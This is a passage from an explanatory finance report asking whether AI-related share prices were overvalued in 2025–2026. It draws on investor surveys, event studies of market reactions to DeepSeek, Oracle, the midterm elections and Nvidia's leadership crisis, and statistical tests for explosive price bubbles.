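With earnings forecast at $367.07 for 2026 and $427.70 for 2027, forward earnings rise by about $5, or 1.2%, each month even if no analyst changes a forecast. A 1% rise in forward earnings in a month when share prices fall is therefore not evidence that the outlook has improved. An investor can see whether analysts have become more optimistic by following the forecast for one fixed year.

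The estimates do show that cuts to analysts' profit forecasts didn't cause the selling. Investors may have expected cuts that analysts hadn't yet made. In 2007, the S&P 500 peaked in October, before analysts published the December forecasts for 2008 that proved 43% too high. Or investors may have changed their minds about later years. At a multiple of 17.7 and a payout of 60%, next year's cash payout is only 3.4% of the share price. Even if analysts were exactly right about 2027, what investors had learned about 2030 could still justify a fall in prices.

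### What the surveys asked

The best-known figure on investor opinion comes from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report, in which 20 of 23 market contacts (87%) named AI as a risk to the financial system. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) compares this with 50% in spring 2026 (10 of 20 contacts). The share was 9% in spring 2025 and 30% that autumn, according to the Federal Reserve's November 2025 report.

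An increase from 10 in 20 to 20 in 23 is probably more than chance, though the New York Fed chose the contacts, mostly from banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms. The wording of the question matters more than the sample. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* shows that the spring survey asked which shocks would do the most damage to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months "if realized". Someone who thinks an AI crash has only a 5% chance but would be terrible should therefore name it. The 87% doesn't measure how likely a crash is, and the contacts weren't asked whether share prices already allowed for one.

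"AI" also covers several fears. 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* lists cyberattacks and complex financing alongside a slowdown in AI profits that could pull the whole market down. Only 52% named a general fall in risky assets. The Fed finished the survey before the November elections and the turmoil in Nvidia's shares, so respondents can't have been reacting to either.

Bank of America asks fund managers every month about their fears and their holdings, which makes its survey more useful here. In November 34% chose an AI bubble as the top "tail risk", an unlikely but very damaging event, up from 23% in October, according to Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) makes clear that the 34% is a share of respondents, not their estimate of the chance of a bubble. Because each manager picks only one top risk, the share choosing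 AI also depends on their other worries. In October more of them chose a disorderly rise in bond yields, so the lower figure for AI that month needn't mean that any of them had become calmer about it.

### Official warnings

Central banks had been warning about AI shares for more than a year. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said share markets were "particularly exposed should expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic". The same day IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said valuations were approaching those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In November 2026 the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said current valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms", and that circular financing made real demand hard to gauge. The IMF's blog had warned about circular deals the month before.

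Most of these warnings are conditional. A central bank's job is to prepare for bad outcomes, so it is right to warn about a crash that has only a 10% chance of happening. The warnings can help investors understand how losses would spread, but they are poor guides to when to sell. The S&P 500 was about 9% higher on 6 November 2026 than on the day of the Bank of England's warning, even after part of the autumn sell-off.

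The most famous warning of this kind came in December 1996, when Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised the question of "irrational exuberance". The S&P 500 doubled over about the next three years, then lost nearly half its value. Its low in October 2002 was still slightly above its level when he spoke.

### "Everyone is worried, so it's priced in"

If that argument were right, managers who feared an AI bubble would have owned fewer shares. Wallstreetcn reports that 32% of the managers surveyed in August 2026 called an AI bubble the top tail risk. In the same survey, the managers' overall allocation to shares was the highest since November 2021, and they held only 3.5% of their assets in cash.

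Managers did sell in November. The share who were "net overweight" in technology fell from 37% to 12%, the biggest monthly drop since June 2006 (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a capital spending cut within six months.

But a net overweight of 12% still means that more managers were overweight technology than underweight. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) explains that the figure is the share of managers who are overweight minus the share who are underweight. If 45 managers in 100 hold more than their benchmark and 33 hold less, the result is 12%, however far their holdings are from the benchmark. Because technology makes up well over a third of the US market, even an underweight manager can have 30% of a US fund in it. *Fund Managers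 Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that cash also fell, from 3.9% of assets to 3.6%, and that only 3% of managers predicted a recession.

A second check is whether investors demanded a higher equity premium, the extra return for holding shares instead of government bonds. The proportion of Fed contacts naming AI as a risk rose from 9% to 87% in eighteen months, yet the equity premium, already well below average in November 2025, was still low a year later. A rise of about two-thirds of a percentage point in the return investors required on shares could explain the fall in the S&P 500's forward P/E during 2026. But the ten-year government bond yield rose by about that much over the same period, from roughly 4.2% to 4.86%, so investors may not have demanded any more compensation for risk.

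A sharp rise in worry had little visible effect on the one price where an effect should have been easiest to find. AI shares alone may still have carried a discount, but the surveys can't be used to measure it.

### Why doubters may not bring the price down

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that the most optimistic buyers set the price when selling short is difficult. The share from earlier is worth 150 if AI demand holds and 50 if it fails. Suppose investors' estimates of the chance of failure are spread evenly from 10% to 70%, and a third of investors have enough money to buy all the shares. The buyers are then the third who put the chance of failure at 30% or less, and the price is 120. The average investor puts it at 40% and thinks the share is worth 110. A survey could find that two-thirds of investors think the share is overpriced, but their opinion wouldn't lower the price because they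 have no shares to sell and can't easily sell short.

More disagreement raises the price. If estimates ranged only from 30% to 50%, with the same average of 40%, the most optimistic third would pay about 113. In the first case, if a tenth of investors were enough to hold all the shares, the price would be 134.

This makes Miller's argument much more relevant to Anthropic than to Nvidia. Nvidia's shares are plentiful and usually cheap to borrow, so pessimists can bet against them. Anthropic sold only about 8% of the company in its listing, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts could hold all the shares on offer. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler studied an extreme case. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm and promised to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed at $95 on the first day, which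 made the Palm shares due to the holder of each 3Com share worth about $142, yet 3Com closed at $82. The mispricing was obvious, but it lasted for weeks because Palm shares were so hard to borrow.

Doubters who could sell may also prefer to wait. In a 2003 model by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, investors discover a bubble one after another, and none knows how many others have noticed. One seller can't burst it, and selling early means missing the gains. Suppose a share rises 3% a month and has a 5% chance each month of crashing by 40% instead. Holding it for another month earns 0.95 × 3% − 0.05 × 40%, or 0.85% on average. Even someone certain that the share is overpriced does better on average by holding it, unless the monthly chance of a crash exceeds about 7%. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel later found that hedge funds had behaved similarly in the dot-com boom, holding a lot of technology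 shares and tending to reduce their holdings of each one before it fell.

The November survey looks a little like this. Managers expected spending cuts and reduced their technology holdings, but more of them were still overweight than underweight, and they held very little cash. But a manager who thinks the shares are fairly priced and a bubble is unlikely would answer the same way.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described what happens to those who do bet against a bubble. Professional sceptics mostly use other people's money, and clients judge them by recent results. Say a fund with 100 of capital sells 50 of AI shares short. If the shares rise 40%, the fund loses 20 and its short position grows to 70. Clients then withdraw another 20. The fund now has 60 of capital against a short position of 70, and to get back to its original proportions it must buy back 40 of shares. It does so when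 the shares are most overpriced, which pushes them up further. Julian Robertson, whose hedge fund firm Tiger Management had refused to chase technology shares, announced in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, that he was closing its funds.

### "Everyone thinks it's a bubble, so it can't be"

Widespread worry about a bubble doesn't mean the market is safe, though some investors read the same surveys that way because they think bubbles need believers. In April 1999, *Barron's* asked professional money managers whether the stock market was in a speculative bubble, and 72% said yes, according to Robert Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance*. The Nasdaq nearly doubled over the next eleven months and then lost 78%. The majority was right, but prices didn't yet reflect its worry, and anyone who acted on it immediately did badly over the next year.

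The good evidence for betting against investors' opinions concerns their optimism about returns. Robin Greenwood and Shleifer compared six sources of data on investors' expectations from 1963 to 2011. Investors expected the highest returns after prices had risen, and returns then tended to be lower than usual. People also put more money into share funds when expectations were high, so the survey answers matched their behaviour. The link between expectations and later returns was fairly weak, so a survey is a poor tool for timing the market.

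Investors can name a tail risk without expecting low returns. Fund managers were very optimistic in August 2026 by the measures closer to Greenwood and Shleifer's, and two of Bank of America's contrarian indicators gave sell signals, one of which appears whenever cash is 4% of assets or less. The market fell that autumn, but one success is weak evidence, especially as elections and fears about data-centre limits contributed to the fall. In November cash was still below 4%, and the bank's strategists didn't see enough fear for a buy signal. Investors who wanted to bet against the crowd would have had to decide whether that meant the 34% who named an AI bubble or the much larger number who still owned the shares.

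## Learning from how prices react to news

Price reactions are a better guide than surveys to whether investors have priced in a risk. If a share price already reflects a risk, repeated news of that risk shouldn't move it. Economists use event studies to measure how much one piece of news moved a share price.

### How an event study works

The analyst should choose the news and the window, meaning the days over which to measure the reaction, before looking at the share price. Anyone who starts from the biggest falls will find some bad news near each one.

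She then estimates the normal return, which is what the share would probably have done without the news. The usual method compares the share's daily returns with the market's over roughly the previous year. The abnormal return is the difference between what happened and what was normal:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

*R* is the share's return, *R_m* is the market's, β is the share's beta, and α is its average daily return apart from market moves.

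On 2 November 2026, Oracle's shares fell 8.8% after it announced plans to raise $20 billion by selling shares and bonds (정, 2026, *뉴욕증시, AI 투자 부담에 혼조⋯나스닥 1.07% 하락*). The S&P 500 fell 0.5%. If Oracle's β is 1.5 and its α is close to zero, its normal return was −0.8% and its abnormal return was −8.0%.

The analyst compares this with how much the share usually moves. If Oracle's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3% a day, a one-day fall of 8.0% is 2.7 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. Over ten days the standard deviation grows to about 9.5%, so the same fall could easily be chance. A short window therefore makes a reaction easier to detect, but it misses any part of the reaction that comes later.

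Finally, she checks for other news from the same day. Meta was considering a bond sale of at least $20 billion, and the chip companies Marvell and Lumentum fell about 13% and 19% despite announcing large mergers. Some of Oracle's fall may therefore reflect wider alarm about AI spending.

AI companies make up almost half of the index, so news that moves their shares also moves the index used to calculate their normal return. Suppose AI shares are 45% of the market and drop 10% on bad AI news, while all other shares are unchanged. The index falls 4.5%. With a β of 1.5, the normal return for an AI share is −6.75%, so the abnormal return is only −3.25%, and the study misses about two-thirds of the effect. Comparing AI shares with shares of companies outside the AI boom avoids this problem.

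### What investors can infer from a fall

The share in the earlier example is worth 150 if AI demand holds and 50 if it fails, so its price is 150 − 100*q*, where *q* is the chance of failure. When *q* changes, the price changes by

$$\Delta P = -\Delta q \times L$$

where *L* is the loss that failure would bring, here 100. As before, an increase in *q* from 30% to 40% takes the price from 120 to 110, a fall of 8.3%.

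But a share at 150, whose owners had ignored the risk, would also drop by 10 if news persuaded them that failure was 10% likely. The size of the fall therefore can't show whether investors had overlooked the risk or had already priced it in and now think it more likely. The price can also fall when the odds of failure haven't changed. In the earlier formula for a share that pays 6 and grows 3% a year, raising the required return from 8% to about 8.5% also lowers the price from 120 to 110.

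Price reactions are more informative when the uncertainty ends. If the danger disappears, a share at 120 rises by 30 to 150, while one at 145, whose owners had barely priced in the risk, rises by only 5. A large rise is therefore good evidence that the earlier price included a large discount for the risk.

The age of the information matters too. News that nobody could have known earlier should move the price in any market, but if the price moves on something already public, investors had probably neglected it. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about cancer research linked to a small company, EntreMed. The shares rose from $12 on Friday to about $52 at Monday's close, although *Nature* and the *Times* itself had reported the research more than five months earlier. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, who studied the case in 2001, found that the shares closed above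 $30 in the following three weeks.

Investors can also overreact to old news. Paul Tetlock found in 2011 that share-price reactions to stale news partly reversed over the next week. An analyst should therefore check whether a fall lasts before taking it as proof that investors had missed something.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17% and lost almost $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models came close to the best American ones and seemed to need far less computing power. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%. The power companies Vistra and Constellation lost more than 20%, while Apple, which was spending little on AI data centres, rose about 3%. This pattern fits investors fearing that AI would need fewer chips and less electricity.

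Most of the information was old. DeepSeek had published its low training cost in December and released its R1 model on 20 January, a week before the crash. The main new fact was that its app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart, which showed demand for the app but little about how many chips a model needs. The crash is therefore fairly good evidence that investors had neglected a risk to Nvidia that was already public.

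They may also have overreacted. If cheap models would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% fall implies that investors raised their estimate of the chance of that outcome by 34 percentage points in one trading day. Nvidia rose 8.9% the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss. Optimists argued that people would use more AI if it were cheaper, and spending on chips did keep growing. So investors may have been wrong both to ignore the news at first and to sell in a hurry later.

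### The sell-off of October and November 2026

AI shares were already sliding in October. The S&P 500 had its worst day since July on 22 October, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reported that by 19 November the index had fallen for six days in a row and was 8.2% below its October record. It fell another 3.7% on 20 November.

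| Date | Main news | S&P 500 | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Renewed doubts about AI shares | −1.2% | |
| 2 November | Oracle to raise $20 billion | −0.5% | Oracle −8.8% |
| 4 November | Midterm election results | +1.6% | Nvidia −3% |
| 5 November | Second day after the results | −4.4% | Nvidia −9.3% |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang leaves Nvidia | −0.4% | Nvidia −4.3% |
| 13 November | Federal Reserve's report | −0.4% | Technology sector −1.7% |
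| 16 November | Next trading day | −1.9% | Nvidia −4.1% |
| 19 November | Anthropic's first day of trading | −2.0% | |
| 20 November | AI sell-off continues | −3.7% | |
| 23 November | Huang returns | +4.7% | Nvidia +31.5% |

Analysts were not cutting their profit forecasts during these weeks, while the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt rose.

### Why Oracle's shares fell when it raised money

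정 attributes Oracle's fall to worries about debt and dilution, the reduction in each existing shareholder's portion of the company. But dilution alone does no harm if the new shares sell at a fair price. If a company worth 100 with 100 shares sells 10 new ones at 1 each, it is then worth 110 with 110 shares, so each share is still worth 1. The fall must reflect what investors learned from the sale, perhaps that Oracle needed more cash than they had thought or that its managers considered the shares expensive enough to sell.

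Paul Asquith and David Mullins found in 1986 that US industrial companies' shares fell by about 3% on average when the companies announced share sales. Oracle's shares fell almost three times as much. If Oracle was worth more than $227 billion before the fall, its shareholders lost more than the $20 billion it planned to raise.

The size and form of the fundraising were new, so this case can't show that investors had neglected Oracle's debts. Lenders clearly hadn't neglected them, since the premium on Oracle's credit default swaps had already more than doubled during the year. More likely, shareholders had priced in some of the financing risk and then found that it was larger or closer than they had thought.

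### The day-late reaction to the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress, and voters in many places backed limits on data centres. Investors knew the main results before trading opened on 4 November. Yet the S&P 500 rose 1.6% that day, then fell 4.4% on 5 November, its biggest one-day drop since April 2025. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) linked the fall to fears that the new Congress could slow data-centre construction.

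An event study's result depends heavily on which days it covers. An analyst who studied only 4 November would conclude that the elections were good for shares, while one who studied only 5 November would conclude that they were very bad. Over both days, the index lost about 2.8% and Nvidia about 12%.

Some share prices reacted promptly. Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that Vistra fell 14% on 4 November and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 13%. But some of the largest technology companies rose that day. Investors may have needed another day to work out that fewer data centres would mean fewer chip sales. If so, they briefly neglected public information.

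The moves on 5 November partly support this explanation. In *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that shares in AMD fell 17.3% and those in GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, fell 7.5%. The hyperscalers Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2–4%. Limits on building would hurt suppliers most, while the hyperscalers would at least save some money.

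But a lot else had happened since the close on 4 November. South Korea's main index fell 5.3% overnight, oil prices rebounded, and Qualcomm and Arm fell about 11% after weak technology earnings. Disappointing chip results would explain AMD's loss at least as well as the elections would, though they would not explain GE Vernova's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not establish that the election was the only cause.

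The size of Nvidia's fall is another reason for doubt. If data-centre limits would lower its value by 30%, a 12% fall implies that investors raised their estimate of the chance of limits by 40 percentage points. That is a large increase for mostly local votes and a change of control in Congress. Investors probably expected limits to lower Nvidia's value by much more than 30%, or were also reacting to something else.

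### The Federal Reserve's report as a test of old information

The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November should have been the best test of whether investors had overlooked the AI companies' commitments. Its $3 trillion total for leases, contracts and guarantees came largely from accounts the seven companies had already published. If investors had read those accounts carefully, the total should have had little effect on share prices.

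The S&P 500 fell 0.4% that day and technology shares fell 1.7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). But Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday But Ends the Week Up* attributed the day's losses to the trouble at Nvidia and to fears of inflation. Investors may not have seen the report before trading ended. In 2025, Bloomberg's *Fed Says Vulnerabilities Tied to Financial Leverage ‘Notable’* (2025) appeared at 4:52 p.m. in New York on a Friday, almost an hour after the close. If the Fed kept to that schedule in 2026, the right window for measuring the market's reaction starts on Monday 16 November.

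Technology shares fell 3.0% that Monday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). Investors were also waiting for Nvidia's results and Anthropic's listing, and they had just heard that Nvidia's board was not considering bringing Huang back. To separate the report's effect from the effects of this other news, an analyst can compare the share price falls of the seven companies it covered with those of AI companies it didn't. If the commitments had shocked investors, the seven should have fallen further than the others.

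The seven companies' shares don't seem to have fallen more than others. Of the seven, Nvidia lost 4.1%, Broadcom 3.9% and Oracle nearly 5%. Outside the seven, AMD lost 5.6%, while Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each lost more than 6%. The comparison is rough, because smaller chipmakers' shares usually swing more, but it provides no evidence that the report caused the fall.

This doesn't prove that investors had priced the commitments correctly. The earlier estimate put the companies' unrecorded commitments at the equivalent of about $1.1 trillion of debt. Suppose investors had overlooked a tenth of that, and the seven companies were together worth $20 trillion. Their shares should then have fallen by about 0.5%, which would be impossible to detect on a day like that Monday. An event study could therefore rule out only a very large oversight.

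### Jensen Huang's departure and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned after a scandal over his private life that also raised national-security concerns. The shares fell 14% at the open but closed only 4.3% lower, at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). AMD and Broadcom rose more than 5% because investors expected them to benefit.

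The 4.3% fall on the day probably understates how much investors thought Huang was worth to Nvidia. Tangermann (2026) notes in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* that the revelations had been coming out for weeks. If investors already thought his resignation was 80% likely, the share price already reflected four-fifths of the loss, and the 4.3% fall was the remaining fifth of a total of about 22%.

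Nvidia lost roughly another quarter of its value by 20 November, although its results on 17 November beat forecasts. On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, and the shares jumped 31.5%, their biggest daily gain since 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) puts the closing price at about $164.50.

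That was about 5% below Nvidia's price before the resignation, and the S&P 500 also fell 5% over that period. So on the day Huang returned, Nvidia recovered everything it had lost relative to the market while he was away. This is strong evidence that investors had discounted the shares heavily because he was gone. Measured by the relief rally, the discount was almost $1 trillion.

But his return coincided with President Donald Trump's statement that he had arranged the deal with the board, so some of the jump may reflect hopes of government support. Short sellers who had to buy back shares could also have pushed the price up. Any discount for losing him would also be separate from a discount for weak AI demand, circular financing or debt.

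The episode is more useful for judging concentration. On the day Huang left, Nvidia's rivals looked likely to benefit, and the S&P 500 fell by only 0.4%. When he came back, the rivals rose too. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reports gains of 6.9% for AMD, 16% for Intel and 19% for Micron. If Nvidia made up 5% of the index beforehand, its shares contributed only 1.6 percentage points of the 4.7% rise. Within eleven days, investors had stopped treating Nvidia's troubles as a problem for one company and begun treating them as a danger to the whole AI build-out. An analyst who had estimated the index's risk from the first reaction would have badly underestimated it.

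CoreWeave rose 22%, Oracle 12% and Dell more than 20%. CoreWeave has relied on Nvidia's backing, so its jump might mean that investors had worried about losing that funding. But renewed hope for chip and server sales would also explain it, and would explain why Dell rose too, since Dell builds servers with Nvidia's chips but doesn't depend on its money.

The recovery was uneven. AI shares dragged the market down again on 24 November (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*), but the S&P 500 still finished its strongest week in more than a year on 27 November (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*).

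### Academic studies of AI news

Researchers can get firmer results by comparing many companies at once. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied US shares after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could do, then compared the most exposed companies with the least exposed. Shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day, so investors evidently hadn't priced in this benefit before the release. But the study measures the expected gains of companies that might use AI, not the risks of the companies that sell it.

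Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed a test in the opposite direction. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian companies with high exposure to the technology returned roughly 9% less during the ban than those with low exposure. Because the ban was unexpected and applied to one country, other AI news is less likely to explain this gap than to explain the falls of November 2026.

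In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields should rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, or to cause a catastrophe they wouldn't survive, because either would give them less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields on government, inflation-protected and corporate bonds typically fell, and stayed lower for weeks.

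In their model, this means investors came to expect either slower consumption growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes, good or bad. Greater uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the result. But there were few releases, and over several weeks bond yields also respond to inflation and central banks.

The finding matters for share prices mainly through the required return. If a release lowers that return by 0.1 percentage points, the share that pays 6 rises from 120 to about 122, even if investors expect no extra profit. An analyst who sees AI shares rise after a release should therefore check bond yields before concluding that investors have become more confident about AI revenue.

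### Too few events and too many explanations

A few dramatic days can't show precisely how much news moves AI shares. If a certain kind of news lowers an AI share by 1% on average, and the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3% a day, an analyst needs about 36 separate events to tell the effect from chance. If she studies ten AI companies on one day, and the correlation between their abnormal returns is 0.5, they provide less information than two independent events.

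Finding an explanation for a price move is much easier than finding an event that caused it. Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026) lists the reasons given for the slide in AI shares over several months, which were first high prices, then high interest rates, then the elections. Each is plausible, and several may be true, but an explanation can't be disproved if a new reason is added after every fall. On 5 November, new data also showed fewer claims for unemployment benefits and stronger productivity, so reporters could have credited the economy if shares had risen that day.

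As early as 1989, David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that many of the largest moves in US share prices had come on days without major news.

An analyst can guard against this by writing down a prediction before the next event, such as the hyperscaler spending cut that about half of fund managers expected in November. Suppose investors think a chipmaker's shares are worth 100 without a cut and 80 with one, and consider the two equally likely. The shares trade at 90 and should fall 11% if the cut comes. If they fall 25%, and no other news explains the difference, investors had underestimated the damage.

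## Testing statistically for overpricing

A prediction about one spending cut tests only whether investors had underestimated that cut. Researchers have also tried to test the broader claim that AI shares cost more than they are worth. Each of their tests needs a model of the right price, so each faces Fama's joint hypothesis problem.

### Three explanations for one high price

Suppose an AI company will pay 6 a share next year, its payments will grow 3% a year, and an analyst thinks investors should require a return of 9%. She values the share at 6 / (0.09 − 0.03) = 100, but it trades at 120. Investors may have made a mistake, or her forecast may leave out a chance to enter robotics that is worth 20 a share. Or investors may require only 8%, in which case the share is worth 6 / (0.08 − 0.03) = 120.

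Waiting may not settle the question. If the price grows in line with the payments, a buyer at 120 earns 5% in cash and 3% in growth, or 8% a year. That is fair if the required return for the risk is 8%, but too low if it is 9%. The analyst was unsure of the required return to begin with, so she still can't tell whether 8% is enough.

Wang and Chen call the gap "residual exuberance" and measure it as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated value. Here the gap is 0.18. A gap that keeps widening while revenue disappoints is better evidence of a bubble than a large gap alone, because bad news about revenue usually makes growth options less valuable.

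### How little one boom can prove

If AI shares are overpriced, their returns should eventually fall short of what investors require. But returns vary so much that a shortfall is hard to detect. The standard error of an average yearly return, which measures how far chance could move it, is the yearly volatility σ divided by the square root of the number of years *T*. To detect a shortfall *d* at two standard errors, a researcher needs

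$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

With a volatility of 30% and a shortfall of 5 percentage points a year, the test needs (60 / 5)², or 144, years of data. Even then, it would detect a true shortfall of that size only about half the time. To detect it four times in five, the test would need about 290 years.

The AI boom had lasted about four years by late 2026. Over that period the standard error is 15 points, so only a shortfall of at least 30 points a year would be detectable. Daily prices don't help, because the average return still depends only on the first and last prices. Adding more companies helps only a little. Ten equally weighted AI shares, each with a volatility of 30% and with correlations of 0.5, have a combined volatility of 22%, which cuts the 144 years of data needed to 79.

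### Testing for explosive prices

Another approach is to examine how the price rises over time. Investors who knowingly pay more than a share's fundamental value expect to sell it for even more. The bubble part of the price must therefore grow, on average, at the required return, say 8% a year. If it has a 10% chance of bursting each year, it must grow 20% in every year it survives, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08.

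Suppose a share has a fundamental value of 100, growing 3% a year, and a bubble of 20 on top, growing 20% a year. At first the price rises 5.8% a year. If the bubble survives for ten years, it makes up almost half of the price, which is then rising 11% a year. Economists call this accelerating growth "explosive".

To test for it, researchers estimate an autoregression, an equation that predicts each price from the one before:

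$$x_t = \mu + \delta x_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here *x* is the price or its logarithm, μ is a constant and *u* is random news. In practice the equation also includes recent price changes, so that short-lived momentum doesn't distort the result. If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to a normal level. If δ is 1, the price follows a random walk, and past prices don't help predict the next *u*. If δ is above 1, the expected gains get larger as the price rises.

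Statisticians call δ = 1 a unit root. Most unit-root tests are designed to detect estimates of δ well below 1, but a bubble test is designed to detect estimates well above 1, in the right-hand tail of the distribution. One common statistic is *n*(δ̂ − 1), where *n* is the number of observations and δ̂ is the estimate of δ. With 500 daily prices and an estimate of 1.002, the statistic is 1.0. Researchers simulate thousands of random walks to find out how often chance alone would produce a value that high.

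A single test of a whole boom and bust can miss the bubble, because the crash makes the price look as though it always returns to normal. In 2011 Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu proposed running the test recursively. The researcher starts with a short sample and adds one observation at a time, recalculating the statistic after each addition. The bubble begins on the first date when the statistic rises above a threshold, and ends when it falls back below. Phillips, Shuping Shi and Yu later let the start of the sample move too, so the test can find several bubbles in one series. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas uses their version to monitor house prices.

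### Which AI shares had explosive prices

Sarkar and Wells ran a recursive test on the daily prices of twelve large AI-related companies. They argue that the 2011 method gives false alarms because it assumes constant volatility. In a turbulent period, ordinary large price moves can push the statistic above a threshold meant for calmer times. They therefore simulated random walks with changing volatility and set their threshold near the 90th percentile of the results, which was about log(*n*)/10, or 0.62 for 500 observations. They date the start of a bubble only if the statistic stays above the threshold for two months.

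They also use a separate threshold for the end of a bubble, log(*n*)/2, because a price that has already been growing explosively behaves differently from a random walk. The table compares their dates with the results of both tests for the whole of 2022–2026.

| Company | Explosive period | Flagged by new test | Flagged by older test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still going when the data ended | Yes | Yes |
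| TSMC | From September 2025, still going | Yes | Yes |
| Micron | From October 2025, still going | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Broadcom, Palantir | Shorter episodes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, ASML | Short episodes | No | Yes |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | None sustained | No | Yes |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 | No | No |

The older test flags eleven of the twelve companies for 2022–2026 and ten of the eleven it could test for 2018–2020. The new test flags six in the later period and only Tesla in the earlier one. Sarkar and Wells reasonably doubt that almost every large technology company was in a bubble in both periods. But their starting threshold is also much higher than the older method's, which would be about 0.02 for 500 observations, so the volatility correction probably isn't the only reason the results differ.

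Even the new results are fairly weak. At a 90% threshold, each test has roughly a one-in-ten chance of flagging a share with no bubble, so testing twelve shares should produce about one false alarm. Of the 95% confidence intervals Sarkar and Wells calculated for δ, only Micron's lay entirely above 1. Their test also misses many bubbles. In the simulations with the most unstable volatility, it identified the start of 66% of bubbles, compared with 62% for the older method. A share that the test doesn't flag could therefore still be in a bubble.

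The dates are of little use to an investor deciding when to sell. Sarkar and Wells give Nvidia's episode as January to August 2024 in one place and November 2023 to September 2024 in another. The "collapse" meant only that explosive growth had ended. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024 and traded at about $164.50 two years later. In the 1990s data, the new test dates the start of the Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, two months earlier than the older test. Anyone who sold then would have missed the boom, and even at its low in October 2002 the index was about a third higher than in April 1995.

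Sarkar and Wells found no explosive period in the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026. If there was a bubble, it was in particular companies or took a form that this test can't detect.

### When profits are explosive too

Micron is the strongest case in the results, yet after its huge rise it traded at only ten times forward earnings in June 2026. An explosive price therefore does not prove overpricing, since the fundamental value may have grown just as fast.

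*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem is, using a model in which a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and the effect then fades. Investors expect the extra growth, so the price rises before the dividends do. Until that growth arrives, the part of the price that depends on it follows the same growth equation as a bubble, although, unlike in a bubble, companies eventually pay out the money.

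In simulated markets of this kind with no bubble, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so in 93% of samples when applied to prices with the long-run trend removed, and in every sample when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimate how much of the price technology can explain, using productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and then test the remainder for explosive behavior. For the dot-com boom, they estimated the relationship on data from 1975 to 1990. The ordinary test flagged the Nasdaq in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. The corrected test flagged only December 1999 to March 2000, the last months before the crash. For the AI rally of 2020–2025, they found no explosive behavior in the remainder.

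A share boom can itself cause companies to buy more computers and file more patents, so the correction may remove part of a bubble along with the effect of fundamentals. Suppose prices are 20% too high and the boom has raised the technology measures enough to explain half of that. The test would then measure an excess of only 10%. A bubble that still shows up after the correction, as in 1999, is therefore convincing, but the test may miss one that exists. This weakness matters especially for AI, because a bubble in AI shares would encourage the data-centre spending that the correction treats as a sign of real value.

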